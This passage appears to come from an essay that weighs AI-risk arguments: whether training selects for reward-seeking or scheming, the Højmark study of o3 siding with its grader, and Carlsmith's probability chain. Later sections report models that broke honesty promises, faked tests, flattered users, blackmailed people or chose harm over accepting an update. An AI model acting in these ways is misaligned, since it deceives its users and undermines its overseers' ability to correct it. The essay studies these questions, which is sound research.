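Even if agents with most goals would seek resources, we still need to know what goals, if any, training will give them. The third alignment claim is that training favours whatever earns high scores, whether or not the developers intended it. Some people support this claim by comparing training with human evolution. Others expect competition between developers to decide which AI systems spread, and others reason about which motives could survive a single training run. All of them infer an AI's motives from the process that selected it, so we should first check whether that process is selection.

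In 1970 the American biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection without mentioning genes. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in these differences (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential success).

| Process | Variation | Heredity | Differential success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | People have different genes | Children inherit them | Some people leave more descendants |
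| Competition between developers | AI systems behave differently | New systems reuse older data, methods and code | Some systems win more users and money |
| Reinforcement learning | A model gives different answers to the same question | The updated weights keep most of what the model does | Answers with higher rewards become more likely |

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection only loosely. A training run usually has one network, so the variation is among that network's answers rather than across a population of competing networks. Gradient descent calculates which way to move every weight instead of relying on chance mutations. Since all the answers depend on the same weights, an update that improves one answer can change many others.

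In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict existing text. This raises the probability of whatever the text contains, even sentences the model would almost never have produced, so this stage doesn't need variation. Traits the model picks up this way come from the people who wrote the text, without having to be selected by a reward.

### The analogy with human evolution

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want sweet food and sex, and many now use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue by analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI selected in training for high scores may come to want something other than high scores. They conclude that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours.

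Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and nothing a person learns gets written back into the genes. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight directly. On this view, evolution is like someone who designs a training algorithm and then lets it run unsupervised, so its surprising results are weak evidence about training a network directly.

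Quintin Pope made a similar objection in 2023 and added that every brain learns afresh from the world it grows up in, so a modern person who loves ice cream is not an ancient brain in new surroundings. This differs from the case of the CoinRun agent, which finished its training before researchers moved the coin.

Barnett and colleagues think learning within a lifetime is the closer parallel to training. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

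This is a strong objection to using evolution as a guide to how far an AI's aims will stray. But although training can adjust every weight, it does so according to each weight's effect on the score, and the score can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same answers. A child whose parents punish lying may become honest or may learn not to get caught, even though learning acts directly on the child's brain. Training also doesn't directly correct a disposition that never affects an answer during training, such as what a model would do with great power.

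Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed animal breeding as a better analogy than evolution in 2022, because developers choose what to reward and can correct the result as they go. He thought that people bred for friendliness would quite plausibly be friendly. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding foxes for tameness in 1959 and succeeded. But Darwin warned that anyone who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the animal unintentionally. If the breeding analogy holds, developers are more likely to get the traits they select for than the evolution analogy implies, but they may get other traits too.

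The evolution analogy makes a weak prediction, because "hard to predict" rules out almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares list examples that they think fit their theory, including models that blackmail people, cheat on programming tasks or flatter users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognizably human behaviours, which a model could have learned from human text. The examples are compatible with both a theory of strange motives and a theory of human ones, so they can't settle the dispute. To settle it, somebody would have to name in advance a behaviour that only one theory predicts.

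### Competition between developers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI systems as a group in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to whichever systems get results. Systems that deceive people or gather influence may then displace systems that don't, even if no developer wants this.

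Heredity is the condition that AI development may not meet. A pigeon breeder changes little from one generation to the next, but a developer can replace the data, the reward and the design all at once. A trait that doesn't last from one model to the next can't build up through selection. Still, developers copy methods that worked for their rivals, and they often train new models on text generated by older ones, so some traits probably carry over.

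Success in the market also depends on what customers notice, so a trait such as flattery can help a product at first and hurt it later. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. People who tried the update before its release had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days after complaints.

Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI found problems and fixed them. Hendrycks could accept this, since customers want products that follow instructions. His argument is more worrying for traits that customers can't see. It implies that safety precautions that cost money and that buyers can't see will become rarer as competition gets stronger. If developers with close rivals kept such precautions as often as developers without close rivals, this would count against the argument,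 but any such comparison would be weak evidence because there are so few leading developers.

### How a trait spreads in reinforcement learning

Within a training run, we can describe selection exactly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation George Price published in 1970 for natural selection also holds for reinforcement learning:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

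Here s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give. The factor ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term, selection, is positive if answers that show the trait become more likely. The second, transmission, covers changes in the same answer's trait score. It is zero for traits visible in the text, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for a trait that researchers measure inside the network, because training can change how the model represents the same text.

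Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The other answers must become 0.95 times as likely, so that the probabilities still add to one. The covariance between whether an answer flatters and the factor by which its probability changes is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the rise in the share of flattering answers from 20% to 24%.

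Training can make flattery more common even when the reward does not target it. If flattering answers also tend to be correct, a reward for correctness makes both more common. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They demonstrated it in a toy model with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but a trait that was more common among good answers spread, and one more common among bad answers declined. A trait that no answer showed could not spread.

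Their example from nature, the long-tailed widowbird, is less convincing. They present the male's tail as a trait that correlates with fitness without causing it. But in the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, so the tail probably contributed to fitness directly.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer somebody had suggested, and they rewarded the model only for correct answers. They measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when somebody had suggested that answer. Over 100 training updates, the equation closely accounted for the changes in this tendency.

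The match is less impressive than it looks because Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so no observation could contradict it. The researchers also calculated ω from the model after each update, so they were accounting for changes that had already happened. Forecasting a change requires a theory of what ω will be.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a forecast. Before reinforcement learning began, the developers measured how common a behaviour was and how much the reward favoured it. Their equation for the reward itself is

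dR/dt = κησ

where R is the average reward, κη is a constant for the training recipe, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for different answers to the same question. If answers are simply right or wrong, σ is 0.5 when the model is right half the time, about 0.1 when it is right 1% of the time, and zero when it is never right. The developers estimated the constant from one run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. These predictions could have failed, and they were useful too, since the developers used them to design ways of suppressing habits such as unnecessary formatting. Another developer's recipe would need its own constant, and perhaps a different equation.

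The equation also shows why variation matters. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a solution, a group of four attempts will contain a success about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Training has nothing to reinforce in a group without a success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with simulated chests that usually opened with a key but sometimes needed a hammer. If the models had encountered enough successful uses of the hammer, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap between their original reward and the best possible one. Training made them more likely to use the key, and perform worse than before, when the hammer was rarely needed.

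A forecaster who says that training will select for deception should also say how often the untrained model deceives and how much more reward it earns when it does. If the model never deceives during training, the forecaster needs another explanation for how deception starts.

### Counting the motives that would fit

Some arguments about training are based on counting the motives that would produce good behaviour in it, without considering how training works in detail. Joe Carlsmith examined the best-known version in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to do this, but only a few are goals that developers want. If training picks from all the goals that would produce good behaviour, it seems likely to pick a schemer's. Carlsmith did not treat this as a proof,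 and put the probability of scheming at about 25% for AIs that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. There are 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones. Suppose a network sees 900 of them, each labelled "yes" or "no" by a simple rule. The remaining 124 strings can be labelled in 2<sup>124</sup> ways, or about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup>, and only one of those ways follows the rule. A network that picked at random among all the labellings that fit what it saw would get about half of the new strings wrong. Real networks do much better on many such rules, so training doesn't pick at random in this way.

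Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that we should count the programs a network might implement and give simpler ones more weight, which correctly predicts that networks will generalize. This defends counting arguments in general but weakens the one about schemers. Suppose each additional bit needed to describe a program halves its weight. Specifying one of 1,024 possible long-term goals takes ten bits, so each of those schemers gets 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have. Together they have only as much weight as one schemer whose goal needed no description. The number of possible goals therefore no longer matters. The argument depends instead on whether scheming is simpler to implement than doing what developers want, which we can't determine by counting.

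Experiments on small agents offer a more direct test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through over 100 different training sequences and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as a driver of the results, which we would not expect if all goals that fit the training were equally likely. Researchers could test that assumption further by training many agents in the same way from different random starting weights. If most of them pursued the same goal in a new environment, the goals that fit would not be equally likely.

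A trained system may also have no goal in the relevant sense. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay on why reward-seeking might emerge, notes that, in the extreme case, a model could memorize a good action for every training environment without ever representing reward. Krakovna and Kramar's result about shutdown would not apply to such a system, because they assume that the agent learns a goal.

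### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

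Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was favoring the grader's preferences over the users'.

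The researchers used this indirect method because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognize a test and act accordingly. Documents about only the grader would not be enough either, because a helpful model might infer that users share the grader's preference. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

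They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
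|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version was mostly following the grader over its developer. It had already broken promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Its behaviour changed a great deal when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty.

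A later version of the model might side with the grader more simply because it is better at absorbing documents. If so, its response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, should also increase. Højmark and colleagues tested this and found that, across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's response to these conflicts changed relatively little during training, while its tendency to side with the grader rose on average.

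Højmark and colleagues also counted how often the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about their grader in a group of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Both did so in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so someone who read only the reasoning could have missed the change.

This study comes closer to a risky test than the other evidence on selected traits. If reinforcement learning had only strengthened useful programming habits, changing the model's beliefs about the grader should not have mattered more at the end of training than at the beginning. But the result comes from one run of a model released in 2025, and the size of the trend varied between tasks. The method also can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its present goals through training.

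Two other findings support the same conclusion. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader lowered the reward it earned in training. This is direct evidence of differential success, because the representation helped the model score well.

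### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

Developers train their models on many kinds of task, partly so that the models learn general skills. *Physics of RL* suggests that this variety may also favour reward-seeking. In its toy model, the AI either reasons about reward or relies on a task-specific habit each time it attempts a task. Training can favour reward-seeking because it works better from the start or because it improves faster with practice. Variety favours reward-seeking if practising it in one environment also improves it in others.

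Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 training steps, and 5% of what a model learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others. Habits don't carry over at all:

| Environments | Practice for each habit | Practice for reward-seeking in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 steps | 100 + 0.05 × 900 = 145 steps |
| 100 | 10 steps | 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 59.5 steps |

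With 10 environments, reward-seeking gets about 1.5 times as much practice as a habit. With 100 environments and the same total amount of training, it gets about 6 times as much.

The essay finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs before it takes over. This depends mainly on reward-seeking improving performance on average and carrying over to new environments at least as well as habits do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help a reward-seeker, which the essay calls "probably pretty unrealistic".

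Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, to help researchers compare and test arguments about training that have mostly been made in words. The team tested the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. As with Price's equation, correctly accounting for a change is easier than forecasting one, so the prediction about variety in *Physics of RL* still needs its own test.

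Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't apply only to reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments too. So is trying to do what the user wants, and when rewards are accurate, varied training should strengthen helpfulness for the same reason it strengthens reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, or where thinking about the grader makes it easier to work out what to do.

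Højmark and colleagues compared versions of o3 that differed in how long they had trained, so their results can't isolate the effect of variety. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same amount of computation and the same share of flawed rewards. Researchers would then use the contrasting documents to measure reward-seeking. They would also have to check that reward-seeking earned extra reward and carried over between environments. If it did both and was still no more common after the most varied training, the prediction would have failed.

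## Keeping conditional predictions apart from prophecies

The last three cases dealt with claims about what happens if certain conditions hold. People who publicly warn about AI often go further and say what will happen. Karl Popper thought turning a conditional prediction into an unconditional one was the central mistake of "historicism", his name for the belief that social science can foretell the course of history.

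### Eclipses and revolutions

In a 1948 lecture, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", Popper said that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, water in a kettle will boil if somebody heats it enough, and a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls their prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders. Scientists can drop the "if" once they know that the conditions hold, as when a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever predicts a rash.

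A forecast of the distant future also requires the conditions to keep holding. Popper thought that scientists could count on this only in systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". In the solar system, his main example, hardly anything from outside disturbs the planets, and they repeat the same motions, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The life cycles of plants and animals come close, because evolution changes them slowly. Human society keeps changing, so Popper rejected the Marxist hope that science could predict revolutions as it predicts eclipses.

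In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he added that historicists mistake trends for laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, so even one that has lasted for centuries, such as population growth, may end within a decade. The growth in AI time horizons behind the *AI 2027* dates is such a trend. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid relying on trends like this. They explain that nobody knows which point on a graph of AI progress corresponds to a system that can kill everyone (*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

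### Predicting what nobody knows yet

In his best-known argument against historicism, Popper says that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict this growth, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concludes that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history.

Mises Wire, which publishes essays on economics and politics, says the key step is the claim that we can't predict the growth of knowledge. That claim is true of the content of a discovery, since anyone who could state it would already have made the discovery. But we can sometimes predict that people will find something out. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to sequence human DNA within 15 years, and they did it in 13. They predicted that they would learn the sequence without knowing what it would be,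 much as Hayek's economist predicts a shortage without knowing which shops will run out.

Another objection is that some outcomes hardly depend on new knowledge. For example, the number of 40-year-olds in 20 years depends mostly on how many 20-year-olds there are now. Popper could accept this, because in a passage that naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he limited his conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. He also explicitly allowed economists to test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

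Forecasts of AI catastrophe are the kind Popper had in mind, because they depend on researchers learning how to build an AI far more capable than people before anyone learns how to make it safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, predicts in *The Problem* that making such an AI safe could take several generations of researchers. This is a forecast about the growth of knowledge, and so is an optimist's prediction that developers will solve the problem in time. If Popper is right, neither side can support its forecast scientifically, though each may still have reasons for its opinion.

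### What the book's title leaves out

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional. The full claim, which the blogger segyges quotes in *counting arguments and ai*, is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. The clause about present understanding largely avoids Popper's argument, because it sets aside whatever researchers may learn about safety in the meantime.

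To turn this conditional into a forecast, somebody has to add four things:

- Construction: somebody builds a superintelligence.
- Date: they do so by a certain year.
- Methods: they still use something like current techniques and understanding.
- Countermeasures: governments don't stop them first.

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. Chess also shows that dates can be much harder to predict than the direction of progress. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. His opponents were right about where chess programs were heading, since a computer beat him 4–0 in 1989, but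 they expected it too soon.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term, and they say that a worldwide halt could prevent it. Two people who accept the 90% and agree that a halt would work can still make different forecasts of extinction because they disagree about politics. If one gives a halt a 30% chance, that person's forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. If the other gives it an 80% chance, the forecast is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

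People can easily drop the condition from the argument when they retell it. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), describes the argument as the claim that "the current trajectory to superintelligent AI will kill everyone". This is a fair summary of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but it assumes that the trajectory will continue.

The condition matters more than usual here, because the warning is meant to prevent it from being met. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". If governments read the book and ban superintelligence, the predicted deaths don't happen, but the conditional remains untested. In a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the danger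 but "wrong about humanity's ability to decide not to die".

Critics also dispute the conditional itself. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The conditional rules out people surviving a superintelligence built with current methods, but nobody can safely test this, so for now the argument rests on its premises.

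### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the premises of a similar argument and gave each one a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, business or persuasion. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

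| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
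| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not kill everyone.

The table lets us separate the forecast from the conditional. If we assume such systems become feasible, we can drop the first premise, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 0.051/0.65, or about 8%. This is still far below MIRI's 90%, but the conditions differ. Carlsmith's systems may be much weaker than a superintelligence, their builders may use better methods, and people may respond to early accidents. Some of the gap therefore exists because the two estimates describe different situations, and the rest reflects disagreement about AI.

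In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying in that note which premises had changed. Fairly small changes would have been enough:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.1% |
| Second premise 10 points higher | 5.8% |
| Third premise 10 points higher | 6.4% |
| First five premises 10 points lower | 1.8% |
| First five premises 10 points higher | 12% |
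| First two premises certain | 9.9% |

Adding ten percentage points to a premise matters more at 40% than at 80%, because the increase is a larger share of the original probability. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.

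### Does multiplying stages give too low a number?

Yudkowsky calls one way of misusing such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the American statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in 2015 that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than expected, so Silver should have raised the chances at later stages.

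Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and an example shows how large it can be. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises each have a 70% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 40% chance on its own, and multiplying the three chances together gives 6.4%. But the correct answer is the average of 0.7<sup>3</sup> and 0.1<sup>3</sup>, which is 17%. Multiplying gives that answer only if we raise the second figure to 62.5% and the third to 69%, because each premise that turns out true is evidence that alignment is hard.

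Carlsmith adjusted for this to some extent. He explains that he gives the fourth premise 65% partly because the second and third make it much more likely. It is hard to tell whether the adjustment was large enough.

The number of premises can also bias the result. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for any premise will get at most 26% from six premises and 7% from twelve, even if the twelve only split the same argument more finely. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This check is weak because Carlsmith chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones.

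The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Using fewer stages can have the opposite effect, because a catastrophe that requires six things to happen may seem more likely when an argument mentions only two of them. Carlsmith gives two other reasons the estimate may be too high. The whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and Carlsmith discusses it most with people who already worry about it. The known biases therefore don't all push the estimate in the same direction.

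### Whether the probabilities are reliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of many similar drivers, but there is no comparable record of species that built superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics, but no theory of AI allows a similar estimate. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good way to check how accurate that judgment is for such rare events.

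Forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. If humanity survives until 2100, the odds favouring the superforecasters' figure over the experts' will rise by a factor of only about 1.03 (0.9962/0.97). Survival would be much stronger evidence against a forecast of 90%, dividing its odds against the superforecasters' figure by about ten. Very confident forecasts are therefore easier to test, though only after the date has passed.

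Carlsmith agrees that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market and asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) shows one difficulty with imprecise premises. It matches its claims to Carlsmith's but warns that they are not identical, so evidence for one version may not support the other. Carlsmith still prefers rough numbers to phrases such as "significant risk", because they show where people disagree. For example, someone who thinks early accidents will lead to strict regulation can lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises and leave the rest unchanged.

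Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about the final figure, since Carlsmith's own range of 1% to 40% covers most of the positions people argue about. But their objection doesn't show that the risk is small, because a confident forecast of safety lacks the same records and theory. The probabilities for individual premises are more useful than their product, as long as readers use them to locate disagreements.

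### When the endpoint is easier to predict than the path

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls", such as when superintelligence will arrive, from "easy calls", which they think include human extinction if somebody builds it. They don't reach that conclusion by multiplying stages. In a passage that Quirk quotes, they point out that anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Similarly, a particular lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up.

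If many routes lead to the same outcome, the probability of any one route understates the probability of the outcome. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. But routes to an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent, because most of them require an AI with goals incompatible with human survival. If no AI has such goals, most of the routes would fail at once.

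Yudkowsky had earlier used chess to make the point about endpoints. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's next move any better than his opponent's, but he expects the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won. This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense because it leaves out nearly all the particulars but could still turn out to be wrong.

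*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, uses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to show why predictions about moves are not enough. If you write down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities, your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

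Readers of Yudkowsky's essay replied that predictable endpoints don't require intelligence. A pinball takes an unpredictable path but still ends up in the hole at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room near that temperature, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. Another reader answered that someone who knew the chances of every bounce could work out where the pinball would end up, but predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to win. The thermostat is closer to the chess case, since predicting the temperature requires knowing the setting and that the heating is powerful enough.

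### What the chess prediction needs

In Hayek's ball game, spectators can predict the kinds of play but not the result. Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game but not the moves. The difference comes from Hayek's assumption that the players are about equally skilled. Chess ratings show how quickly the result becomes predictable as the gap in skill grows. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

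E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 2,450 | 99.9999% |

Matches between Kasparov and early computers were near the top of this table. According to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), he beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in 1997 and drew 3–3 with the program Deep Junior in 2003. An amateur's game against the modern program Stockfish is near the bottom. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal estimates his own chance of winning at 1 in 1.3 million.

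A large gap in skill is possible only if the game leaves room for better play. Arbital notes that in a very simple game with fixed rules, people may already know the best play, so no machine can do better. Nobody can outplay a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, for example. Yudkowsky's chess parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of a player who believes that nobody can be much better than the top players he knows. He is wrong about chess, since chess engines now play far better than the best humans.

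The starting position matters too. Even Stockfish would lose to titotal if it had only a king, and titotal set out to find how many extra pieces a weak player needs to beat it. People currently have a considerable advantage because they control the power stations, factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares still say it is a very easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and they compare people to the Aztecs facing guns. Their argument is strong if the AI surpasses people in every capacity, as MIRI's definition requires. But that makes their claim conditional on a large gap in ability. A forecaster still has to show that developers will build such an AI before weaker systems cause enough trouble for governments to intervene.

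Several AI systems of similar ability might also oppose each other, as in Hayek's evenly matched game. Nobody could then predict which would win, but people might lose whichever AI won.

The hardest condition to meet is knowing the goal. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can expect to reach the airport because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives well and knows the way. If he didn't know where his friend wanted to go, he could predict only that they would probably get there.

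Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, but MIRI argues that most goals require resources and control, and that most of the worlds it might aim for would have no room for people. MIRI compares good outcomes to winning lottery tickets. Its argument combines two kinds of easy call. The chess case supports the claim that the AI would get what it wants, and the lottery supports the claim that what it wants would be fatal to us.

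The lottery is an easy call because its organizers draw the numbers at random, and the ice cube is an easy call because physicists know how heat spreads. Training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random, so we can't infer how likely a fatal goal is from the number of possible ones, and the counting argument about schemers has the same problem. segyges objects that similar reasoning would rule out the autocorrect on a phone, which finds a good word although most possible words are wrong. MIRI can reply that autocorrect gets constant feedback on its mistakes, whereas nobody could correct a superintelligence after it had taken control. That is a good reason to worry about errors in its goals, but it doesn't show how likely they are. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

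The claim that a prediction is an easy call needs support. Quirk searched the book for examples and found one that Yudkowsky and Soares admit failed. The flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a fall of about ten kilometres when her plane broke up in 1972. One failure is compatible with a very high success rate, because many other people have died in plane crashes. We can learn how often this call fails from crash records. There are no such records for superintelligence, so the case for an easy call there depends on finding out which goals training produces and how often.

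## Testing claims about future systems on present ones

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone testing a claim about one has to derive a prediction about existing AI systems. This requires the auxiliary assumption that present systems resemble future ones in the respect the claim is about.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the resemblance between present and future systems will hold where it matters most. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but that the ideas have to work "on the first try" after that point. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. AIs in this middle range could sometimes resist control, and developers could observe and correct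 the problems. A long middle period would allow more tests, but they would not show that an AI will behave the same way once it is able to take over.

### The charge of explaining everything afterwards

In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues argued that the case for AI doom is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they object that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that AI this capable would be easy to make friendly. They also say that when new evidence seemed to challenge the pair's views, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their theory had always been compatible with it.

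Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence. On their book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six cases:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed people and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person rather than accept an update, or at least acted this out.
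- Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on programming tasks.
- xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions.

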